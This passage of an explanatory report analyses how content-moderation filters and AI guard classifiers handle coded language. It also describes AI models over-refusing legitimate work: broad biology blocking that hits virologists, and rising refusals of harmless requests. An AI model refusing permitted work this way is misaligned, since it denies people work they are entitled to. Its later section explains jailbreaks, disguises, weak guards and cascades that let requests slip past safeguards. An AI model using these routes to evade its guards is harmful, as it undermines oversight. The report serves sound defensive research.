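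| Twitter | 7 million | One post in seven contains a known term | 2.5% | 4.6% |

Sasse and colleagues write that earlier methods scored below 5% on every dataset and that EarShot improved on them by 2 to 20 points. But their detailed results include a 5.9% score for an earlier method on Reddit and show gains of about 2 to 17 points. The Twitter collection was also easier than real-world data because the researchers added a million tweets containing known terms.

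The choice of score strongly affects which version of EarShot looks best. The reported rates for Twitter imply that there were 136 dog whistles to find. The version with the highest F0.5 suggested about 20 words, of which two were right. Another version found 82, but it made roughly 8,700 suggestions and its F0.5 was only 1.2%. A reviewer who spent a minute on each suggestion would need about 145 hours to check them all. A large platform could manage that, and might prefer 82 new terms to two. Some of the suggestions counted as wrong may also have been real dog whistles missing from the reference list.

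EarShot usually returned older, better-known dog whistles and often missed ones coined since 2020, although it found a few newer ones on Reddit. No method found any of the emoji. On Gab, EarShot mostly returned open slurs, probably because it used a hate speech classifier to select posts, while word embeddings found subtler terms. The language models' training data may also have included the reference list, in which case the scores would overstate how well the models detect new terms. These were small open models from 2023 and 2024, though, and current ones would probably do better.

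Some later systems skip the list of candidates and judge each use of a word by its context. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (2025) describes a detector for drug slang that learns from the text around a term rather than from the term itself. The detector outperformed earlier methods on two hand-labeled collections and handled unseen terms better.

### Confirming what a word means

A candidate term may be an ordinary word, a private joke or a rumor. *New Terms, New Toxicity* describes a procedure for checking Chinese terms. The researchers collected candidates from slang websites, earlier datasets and comments on Weibo. They searched Google for each term and had a language model decide from the top nine results whether it had a harmful meaning. Human reviewers checked the answers in two rounds, which left 974 terms.

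The same researchers trained a small language model, SeTox, to search the web whenever a post contains a term it may not understand. They tested it on 490 harmful sentences and 134 harmless ones. The false alarms below follow from the reported accuracy figures:

| System | Harmful sentences caught | False alarms out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Five commercial moderation services | 0–26% | 0–8 |
| GPT-4o, without search | 56% | 0 |
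| Gemini 3 Flash, without search | 92% | 4 |
| SeTox, with search | 93% | 2 |

Search helped most with terms that SeTox's underlying model could not define. SeTox caught 94% of the harmful sentences containing these terms, compared with 85% for a version trained without search. That version evidently learned a lot about suspicious usage from its training examples, though it often explained its correct verdicts wrongly. Without searching, Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model, did almost as well as SeTox.

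An AI model wrote the harmful sentences, with instructions to convey the harm only through the coded term. Real posts may contain more clues or be more ambiguous. The test also had only 134 harmless sentences, too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 4% with much confidence.

The researchers counted a term as harmful only if the harmful meaning appeared on the first page of search results. This rule protects people from a filter that acts on an obscure or disputed meaning, but it also means they can't confirm that a term is harmful until somebody has explained it publicly.

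### Changing the filter

Once an operator has confirmed what a coded word means, the simplest change is to add it to a keyword filter. This can take a day or less, as it did at YY. Updating a trained classifier requires new labeled posts and another round of training.

An operator can also give a classifier examples to compare posts with. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at TikTok that flags new videos that closely resemble known bad ones. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier built at Meta that looks up the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones before classifying an input.

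With a language model, the operator can rewrite the policy in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) was an early description of this approach. The companies report the following speeds:

| Change | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier | Five days on average | Liang and colleagues |
| Retrain a classifier | Several days to weeks | Chen and colleagues |
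| Add example videos | Within one day | Liang and colleagues |
| Add example texts | Minutes to hours | Chen and colleagues |
| Rewrite a policy for GPT-4 | Hours instead of months | OpenAI |

The companies reported these figures about their own systems, and the figures cover different parts of the work. OpenAI's figure of months includes developing the policy. Meta's figure of minutes to hours covers the time for a change to take effect, but not the time to find good examples.

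Liang and colleagues report that adding examples to TikTok's system cost over 80% less than the usual process for handling a new trend. In three trends with 486 videos, the system caught 96% to 100% of the videos, while the existing classifier caught 1% to 2%. But the classifier had not been trained on these trends, so the comparison shows how useful examples are before retraining, not whether they work better than retraining. Videos in a trend also tend to look alike. But two videos that use "accountant" as a coded word may have nothing else in common, so an example of one may not help to find the other.

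Meta's results depended heavily on which examples the library contained. Chen and colleagues tested their classifier on an unfamiliar collection of prompts and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all possible thresholds and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The area rose from 0.229 to 0.791 when they added 1,691 examples from the same collections as the test prompts. An operator facing a new coded word would have far fewer examples at first.

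### When the rule changes but the post does not

A change in policy, like a change in a word's meaning, can alter a post's correct label even when the text stays the same. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a policy change at Xiaohongshu, the company behind RedNote. They collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, and experts sorted the posts into four levels of risk. Revised rules then changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

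Their system, CaseLaw, retrieves the 16 most similar past cases, and those that are similar enough vote with their current labels. To apply a new policy, people relabel the old cases. The table gives average precision and recall across the four levels:

| Method | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 50% / 50% | 46% / 46% |
| Retrained language model | 77% / 77% | 65% / 66% |
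| Class-RAG | 80% / 79% | 66% / 66% |
| CaseLaw | 85% / 84% | 83% / 83% |

The retrained model's drop is about what one would expect if nobody trained it again on the revised labels. If a fifth of the labels change at random, a model that gets 77% right and ignores the change would keep about

0.77 × 0.80 = 62%,

plus any posts that its old errors now happen to fit. The table therefore doesn't show that retraining works badly. Nor was CaseLaw's update free. Its library had 40,000 cases, so if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases needed new labels. Lu and colleagues don't report how long that took.

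The language model with the policy in its prompt did worst, before and after the change. Rewriting a policy is quick, but a model may still apply a subtle rule badly. A rewritten policy also solves only part of the problem with coded words. A rule against selling drugs still applies when a drug gets a new nickname, but the model has to recognize the nickname. An operator can define the nickname in the prompt. Describing general techniques there, as Firoozfar and colleagues did, may also help with words nobody has listed yet.

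### How many words are ahead of the filter

Suppose a community introduces new coded words at a steady rate, and each stays unlisted until the operator catches it or people abandon it. On average,

unlisted words in use = new words per week × weeks until each is caught or abandoned.

This is an instance of Little's law, a standard result about queues. For the rate of new words, take the Instagram study, where people produced at most about 22 altered spellings a month after the hashtag ban, or five a week. Suppose also that an operator needs three weeks to notice a word, one week to confirm it and five days to change the filter:

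| Situation | Weeks per word | Unlisted words in use |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 + 1 + 0.7 = 4.7 | 24 |
| Changing the filter takes one day | 3 + 1 + 0.1 = 4.1 | 21 |
| Noticing a word takes one week | 1 + 1 + 0.7 = 2.7 | 14 |
| People abandon half the words after one week | (1 + 4.7) / 2 = 2.9 | 14 |

Cutting the delay from five days to one, as TikTok reported doing, removes only three words from the total. Noticing words sooner would help much more, if the assumed three weeks for that step is realistic, but it is also the step where EarShot did worst on recent terms.

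The community is ahead of the filter in all four situations, but its lead doesn't grow. It would grow if new words arrived faster than the operator could process them and people kept using the old ones. With five new words a week and enough staff to confirm four, the backlog would grow by 52 words a year. So "communities outpace filters" can mean either a constant lead of a few weeks or a widening gap. The studies of Instagram, Weibo and TikTok don't measure both the rate at which new words appear and the delay before the filter catches them on the same platform.

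The number of unlisted words is also a poor measure of harm. One word that thousands of people use for a year can matter more than 20 words that a few people try for a week.

### Precision when violations are rare

Catching words sooner means acting on weaker evidence, which raises the risk of false alarms. The size of that risk depends on how common violations are. Let π be the share of posts that break the rule, R the recall, and F the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable posts that the filter flags. Among N posts, the filter correctly flags πRN and wrongly flags (1 − π)FN, so

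precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, provide realistic values for R and F. They work at Roblox and built a safety classifier that can apply categories of violation it did not encounter in training. To choose models for labeling their data, they compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human experts. GPT-4o had a recall of 90.36% and a false-alarm rate of 9.34%. Its F1 of 0.856 implies that about 31% of the examples were violations. Keeping R and F the same, its precision at lower shares would be:

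| Share of posts that break the rule | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 81% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 9% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 103 |

If one post in 1,000 breaks the rule, then for at least half of GPT-4o's flags to be correct, it must wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 acceptable posts. Its false-alarm rate would probably be lower on everyday posts than on these examples, many of which were hard to judge. But even if a filter scores very well on a test where a third of the examples are violations, most of its flags can be wrong on a platform where violations are rare.

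A keyword filter flags every post that contains a listed word, so its precision for that word is the share of those posts that break the rule. Carpenter and colleagues found 492 tweets with the word "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or the makeup brand Fenty. They report that 33 of these (6.7%) were about opioids, though their detailed tables show 37 (7.5%). By either count, a filter that blocked the word would block more than 12 unrelated tweets for each one about opioids.

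Keyword matches were more often relevant in Benzoni's search for antisemitic posts, at 30–50%. Many of those keywords were slurs with few innocent uses, and a large share of the posts came from extremist forums. Even so, finding about 305,000 relevant posts would have meant discarding between 305,000 and 710,000 others.

A language model can remove many of the false alarms that a keyword filter produces. GPT-5 flagged 33 of the "fenty" tweets and all were about opioids. Yet the share of relevant posts still matters, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show:

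| Word | Share about opioids | Gemini's false-alarm rate | Gemini's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fenty" | 7.5% | 1.3% | 86% |
| "Smack" | 0.5% | 0.8% | 38% |

Gemini wrongly flagged a smaller share of the unrelated "smack" tweets than of the unrelated "fenty" tweets. Its precision on "smack" was still less than half its precision on "fenty", because so few people who wrote "smack" meant heroin.

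### Testing and retiring entries

An operator can estimate how many false alarms a filter change would cause before making it. Someone who read 100 random tweets containing "fenty" would find around seven about opioids, which is enough to show that blocking the word would be a mistake. The operator could still use the word to select posts for a language model to check, which costs much less than running the model on every post. But any post without a word on the filter's list would still get through, because the model would never check it.

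TikTok's similarity search includes a test that could also serve for retiring old entries. Over a recent period, the system counts the n videos that an example retrieved and the r that were really violations, and calculates

p = r / n.

If p is above a threshold, an example stays in use. The method assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. Liang and colleagues adjust the examples and similarity thresholds continuously, because a trend can change while the system tracks it.

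The same test would work for keyword entries. As harmless uses of a word such as "goyslop" increase, the entry's precision falls, even if the number of antisemitic posts stays the same. An operator who only adds words would not notice this. But r depends on people checking a sample of the flagged posts. If nobody does, an entry can keep producing false alarms indefinitely.

### Who bears the false alarms

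False alarms affect some groups more than others. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found hate speech classifiers treated features of African American English, words for minority groups and reclaimed slurs as signs of toxicity. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or affection.

Chance and Chang tested whether language models have solved this problem. They ran four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs (against Black people, gay people or women). At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, and about 59% used the slur in a reclaimed sense.

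The systems' agreement with the community's majority verdict ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post. Results were worst for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system agreed with the community less often than chance would predict.

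Excessive caution explains only some of the systems' errors. OpenAI's moderation system often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but also gave many derogatory uses of the slur against women scores near zero. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labeled both reclaimed and derogatory posts "hate", although its written policy covers only content that demeans or dehumanizes people. A better policy would not have fixed this because the model wasn't applying its existing policy.

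Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use raised the F1 score for recognizing reclaimed posts by 0.11 to 0.27 in four systems but lowered it in two. Google's ShieldGemma improved from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this gain to a general drop in the scores it gave posts rather than better judgment, and warn that it might miss more real abuse. But those scores dropped about twice as much for reclaimed posts as for derogatory ones, so the definitions may have helped it slightly in telling them apart.

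Part of the disagreement may come from missing information. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group. A moderation model that receives only the text lacks this context, and the same sentence can be friendly from one person and abusive from another. WildGuard was also built to screen requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. And 141 of the 300 posts came from DynaHate, so some were deliberate attempts to fool a classifier.

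Health educators face a different problem, because they have to name the subjects that filters look for. One tweet that Carpenter and colleagues counted as opioid-related warns that illicit fentanyl is dangerous and calls for funding to fight the epidemic. A researcher tracking the subject would want to find this tweet, but a filter that removed every opioid-related post would delete the warning. Precision at finding posts about opioids therefore overstates precision at finding posts that break a rule against selling or promoting drugs.

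The evidence of false alarms affecting sexual assault survivors and people who teach about assault is mostly individual accounts, such as that of the TikTok creator whose video was removed over the word "harassment". Better discovery of coded words could make things harder for them. Sasse and colleagues warn that a system like EarShot could expose language that protects activists or marginalized groups, and could mistake minority communities' ordinary vocabulary for dog whistles. They recommend that people review its output before anyone acts on it.

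### Whether newer models make fewer mistakes

On the Chinese terms, newer models caught many more harmful sentences with few extra false alarms. GPT-4o (2024) caught 56% and Gemini 3 Flash (late 2025) caught 92%, with no more than four false alarms among 134 harmless sentences. In the opioid study, newer models weren't consistently better. On the "smack" tweets, GPT-4 raised 9 false alarms, slightly more than GPT-5 but far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

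Perspective scored near the bottom on reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's test, so some language models are an improvement on it. But the test also shows that replacing an old classifier with a language model doesn't by itself solve the problem. The results may not hold for current models, since those tested were mainly from 2024 and much stronger ones are now available. Even so, a better model would still need information about who is speaking and to whom.

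### When to accept a miss

Suppose a share p of the posts containing a word break a rule. Let M be the harm from leaving such a post up and A the harm from penalizing an acceptable one. Blocking the word does more good than harm only if

p × M > (1 − p) × A, or M / A > (1 − p) / p.

To justify blocking "fenty" (p = 0.067), a missed post would have to be about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. For ISD's keywords as a whole, the required ratio is between 1 and 2.3. A credible threat of violence might justify blocking a word even at a ratio of 14, but a mild insult would not.

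The calculation also depends on what happens to a flagged post. If a platform deletes the post or closes the account, A is large. If it sends the post to a reviewer or shows a link to a helpline, A is much smaller, and the platform can tolerate more false alarms. This is why Carpenter and colleagues prefer high recall for a first screening that people will check. Sasse and colleagues chose a score that favors precision so that reviewers would have fewer suggestions to read.

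M and A usually fall on different people. Missing a coded insult harms the person it targets, while removing a reclaimed word harms a member of a group that such insults often target. An average for the whole platform can therefore look acceptable while one community gets most of the false alarms. An operator can check for this by measuring the false-alarm rate separately for each group's posts, as Chance and Chang did for each slur, before deciding how many misses to accept.

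## Classifiers that guard AI models

Companies that offer AI models to the public also have to weigh misses against false alarms, and some misses could be extremely harmful. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. When a user asked about lab results or school biology, a less capable model answered instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected and accepted many false alarms because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

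A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks use coded words, so the classifiers that guard AI models have a version of the same problem as social media filters.

### One request, three checks

A guarded model usually has a classifier on each side of it. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, describe the process in four steps:

1. An input classifier examines the user's message.
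2. If it finds a violation, it blocks the message. Otherwise the message goes to the model, which generates a response.
3. An output classifier examines the response.
4. If it finds a violation, it blocks the response. Otherwise the user receives it.

The model itself provides another check, because developers train it to refuse harmful requests even when the input classifier has let them through.

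Suppose a user asks how to make an illegal drug but calls it "florp", and the input classifier misses the request. If the model can't work out what "florp" means either, its answer will be useless. If it can, it may refuse, or it may answer with the instructions, which an output classifier can flag without decoding "florp". A response that also uses coded words is harder to catch, especially for a classifier that isn't given the question.

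How much protection the three checks give together depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose the input classifier misses 30% of disguised requests, the model fails to refuse 10%, and the output classifier misses 20% of the harmful responses. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.6%.

If the same requests defeat all three checks, the share could be as high as 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests.

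### How this differs from social media

| | Social media filter | Guard on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to decode the disguise | Other people | The AI model |
| What the operator can check | The post, the replies and the account | The request, the response and the account |
| What happens after a miss | The platform can still remove the post | The user already has the answer |
| What one success can bring | One more post online | A method that may work for many requests |
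| Feedback to the person evading | Often unclear | Usually immediate |

Users who disguise a request to an AI model still have to make it understandable to the model, but the model has learned far more codes and languages than any person. No community has to adopt the coded word, so the findings about how such words spread and how long they last have little bearing here. Users also can't teach the model a private code out of the operator's sight, because any explanation is part of the conversation and is available to a guard classifier that processes the whole conversation.

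Disguise can also make the model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions with and without two kinds of disguise. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Since guessing among four options would get 25% right, the model kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first disguise and about half with the second. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, worry about this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

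On social media, a filter that catches 90% of coded insults prevents most of the harm. With an AI model, one dangerous answer might matter more than thousands of insults, though a single answer may not be enough. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If such a person needed eight answers and the safeguards missed each request independently 20% of the time, the chance of getting all eight on the first try would be

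0.2⁸ ≈ 1 in 390,000.

But the misses are not independent if the same disguise works for every question. Researchers use the term "universal jailbreak" for a method that works for most questions in a field. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks includes breadth as one of four factors, along with how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could discover it.

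### Repeated attempts

TikTok creators often can't tell why a video lost views. By contrast, Fable 5 notifies users when its cybersecurity and biology filters trigger, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Notifying users is fairer to people with legitimate questions, but it also lets an attacker try different wordings and see which ones trigger the filters.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor. If each attempt were independent, someone who made eight would get past Astra's refusals at least once with a probability of

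1 − 0.915⁸ = 51%.

The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would be 98.5%. These are the chances of getting past the model's refusals alone, and the classifiers would still have to miss the request or the response. OpenAI also runs a test that accounts for repeated attempts. Automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

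Someone searching for a jailbreak may have to send hundreds of suspicious requests, which makes the account easier to notice than any one message. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests and gives its monitoring systems more context. A social media platform can monitor accounts too, but a person who posts a coded word once may never do so again. Account monitoring helps less if the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

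### When the guard is weaker than the model

Companies usually make a guard smaller and cheaper than the model it protects, because it has to screen nearly every exchange. The guard may therefore fail to decode text that the larger model can. For instance, if GPT-4o had guarded DeepSeek-R1 in the test with altered Chinese idioms, at least a third of the idioms would have been readable to the model but not to its guard. The guard might still have flagged some of them for looking odd.

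OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a model that applies a written policy by reasoning about it. The report says that running this model on all of a platform's content takes too much time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version will assess. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such arrangements, called cascades, to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which had a first stage that needed little computation and rejected most of the negative cases. The stronger classifier in a cascade never checks what the first stage misses, and the same weakness arises when a keyword list selects posts for a language model.

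A linear probe avoids part of this problem by using the guarded model's own calculations. As the model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. The probe turns these into a probability with the same kind of formula as the word-count classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢaᵢ))

Here aᵢ is an activation instead of a word count. If the model has inferred that "florp" is a drug, its activations may reflect this, and the probe can learn to use them even though "florp" was never in the probe's training data. A probe also needs much less compute than a separate classifier. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

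### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples it generates from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and what to allow. The original 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier that examined responses without the questions. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

Testers later found ways to get past this design, some of which took advantage of the output classifier not having the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built three successors:

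- The exchange classifier evaluates the response together with the question while the model is still generating it.
- The two-stage cascade has a small exchange classifier check everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
- The production system has a probe check everything and pass about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. It then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

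To compare the classifiers, Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the questions and its answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
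|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. Assuming the older design still added about 23% to the compute needed to run the model, the production system would add less than 1%.

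The evidence that the new systems are harder to get past is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, which is somewhat better evidence. But attempts by the same person aren't independent, and the guarded models and some of the questions changed between tests.

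Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and none found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues emphasize that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests. Much of that drop came before the new designs, since their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The production system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. Its 0.050% rate was measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which it flagged requests without blocking them. That rate includes any correct refusals, so at most one request in 2,000 was a false alarm.

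The exchange classifier also provides some evidence on whether context helps detect coded language, which the tests on isolated social media posts couldn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues say coded language and metaphors are easier to identify when the classifier sees the question as well as the response. The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the older design, but it had only two in total, and the figures cover all jailbreaks, not just those that use coded language.

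### Unfamiliar wordings

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes "behavioral safety", in which a model refuses particular wordings, from "structural safety", in which it avoids the harm however someone words the request. It recommends that evaluators report the gap between success rates for known and new attacks. A keyword split serves a similar purpose for social media classifiers.

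Disguising an unsafe prompt changes its text but not its correct label, as with "V1agra", and can make a classifier much less likely to block it. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on 100 unsafe prompts. Llama Guard blocked 72% of them in plain language, but 50%, 20% and 12% when they were disguised in three different ways.

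Yang and colleagues then built a guard that looks for unusual prompts as well as unsafe ones. It is based on GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters. For each prompt, it calculates the distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the model's numerical representation of the prompt, μ is the average representation for safe or unsafe prompts, and Σ describes how much the representations vary. If both distances exceed a threshold, the system treats the prompt as unusual and uses it for further training.

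The system detected 95.5% of 1,050 disguised prompts with a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If one request in 1,000 were disguised, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct:

0.001 × 0.955 / (0.001 × 0.955 + 0.999 × 0.035) = 2.7%.

It could therefore help an operator choose prompts for review, but blocking everything it flagged would cause far too many false alarms.

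After the system flagged a new type of disguise, it needed a median of two training updates to reach its best detection rate, compared with four for Llama Guard. It screened a prompt in 0.01 seconds, while the larger Llama Guard model took 1.10 seconds. Updating the system had little effect on its performance on ordinary prompts, where its F1 score stayed at about 0.85.

This is much faster than the days or weeks that companies report for retraining a classifier, but the experiment left out the slowest steps. Every prompt used for the updates was a real attack, so nobody had to check which flagged prompts were harmless. In use, the system could learn from its own false alarms and begin to block harmless text that looks unusual, such as program code. The guard had also trained on 17,176 jailbreak prompts to learn what unusual text looks like, so its training data may have included disguises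 similar to some in the test.

### Unfamiliar categories

A guard can also miss a request because its training didn't cover that type of harm. Zheng and colleagues tried to solve this with RSafe, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. They trained it on about 10,000 public examples. They rewarded it for correct verdicts and for using the required format, but didn't grade its reasoning.

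They tested it on WildGuardTest, a collection that was not in its training data. The table shows F1 scores:

| Guard | All prompts | Plain prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.482 | 0.595 | 0.314 |
| Llama Guard | 0.772 | 0.872 | 0.609 |
| RSafe | 0.772 | 0.845 | 0.668 |
| RSafe, given the test's categories | 0.823 | 0.899 | 0.717 |

With its usual policy, RSafe was no better than Llama Guard overall, though it did better on adversarial prompts. It outperformed Llama Guard when Zheng and colleagues gave it the categories that the test's creators had used. Someone had to know what to describe, as with the description of disguises that helped GPT-5.4. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that RSafe can't make full use of its ability to apply new categories if the operator can't define a new kind of harm.

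Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox Guard 1.0, an 8-billion-parameter model, on more than 384,000 examples. On Roblox's own test, which includes categories such as advertising and directing users off the platform, it had an F1 of 0.796, compared with 0.035 for Llama Guard 3. But they had generated much of the training data from Roblox's policies. Without that data, the model's F1 on the test fell to 0.203, while GPT-4o scored 0.663 with no special training. The 0.796 is therefore evidence that training on the relevant policies helps, but not that the model can handle categories it has never encountered.

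Results on public tests are better evidence of that ability. Roblox Guard had the highest F1 of seven systems on ToxicChat (0.791) and SafeRLHF (0.699), neither of which was in its training data. It came sixth on XSTest, which tests for excessive caution. Checking a typical exchange took about 0.87 seconds, a delay users would notice if every answer had to wait for the check.

### Requests in Igbo

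A guard can also miss requests that nobody has disguised. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected 440 requests for articles based on false claims and translated them into eight languages. By substituting people and places from 195 countries, they created more than 83,000 requests per language. They then recorded how many Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe:

| Language | Requests flagged |
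|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3% |
| Arabic | 46.7% |
| English | 42.6% |
| Nepali | 42.2% |
| French | 37.8% |
| Turkish | 33.8% |
| Farsi | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 9.1% |

Many of the requests didn't fit any of Llama Guard 3's categories, which helps explain why it missed more than half even in English. The requests were the same in every language, so this can't explain why it flagged so few in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues attribute the low Igbo result to limited training data, but the amount of data can't explain the whole ranking, since Llama Guard 3 flagged more requests in Urdu than in English.

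An Igbo word may be as unfamiliar to a guard model as a new code word, but the person who writes it isn't hiding anything. Blocking unfamiliar languages would therefore penalize their ordinary speakers, much as filters already penalize some speakers of African American English.

A weak guard classifier is most dangerous when the model it protects works well in the language of the request. GPT-4o wrote the requested articles less often in Igbo than in the other languages, possibly because it was less capable in Igbo. As models improve in such languages, more harmful requests could succeed unless the guards improve too.

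### False refusals in the newest models

By August 2026, Fable 5 was passing about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. To achieve this, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier still blocks much professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development, so many of the false alarms affect people with good reasons to discuss dangerous subjects, as happens with health educators on social media.

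Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution and calls these a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised requests but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, a later version, has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5, its less capable model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest severity level.

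OpenAI's biology tests show a similar trade-off in the model's own refusals:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Possible harmful or legitimate use, handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless, not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. If 100 of every million biology requests were severe and the rest harmless, Astra would give 5.5 fewer unsafe responses per million requests and about 11,000 more unnecessary refusals, or about 2,000 for each unsafe response avoided. The real numbers are probably lower, because the tests include prompts from people trying to make the model fail. Even at 2,000 to one, the trade could be worthwhile if an unsafe response might help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be hard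 to justify for a coded insult.
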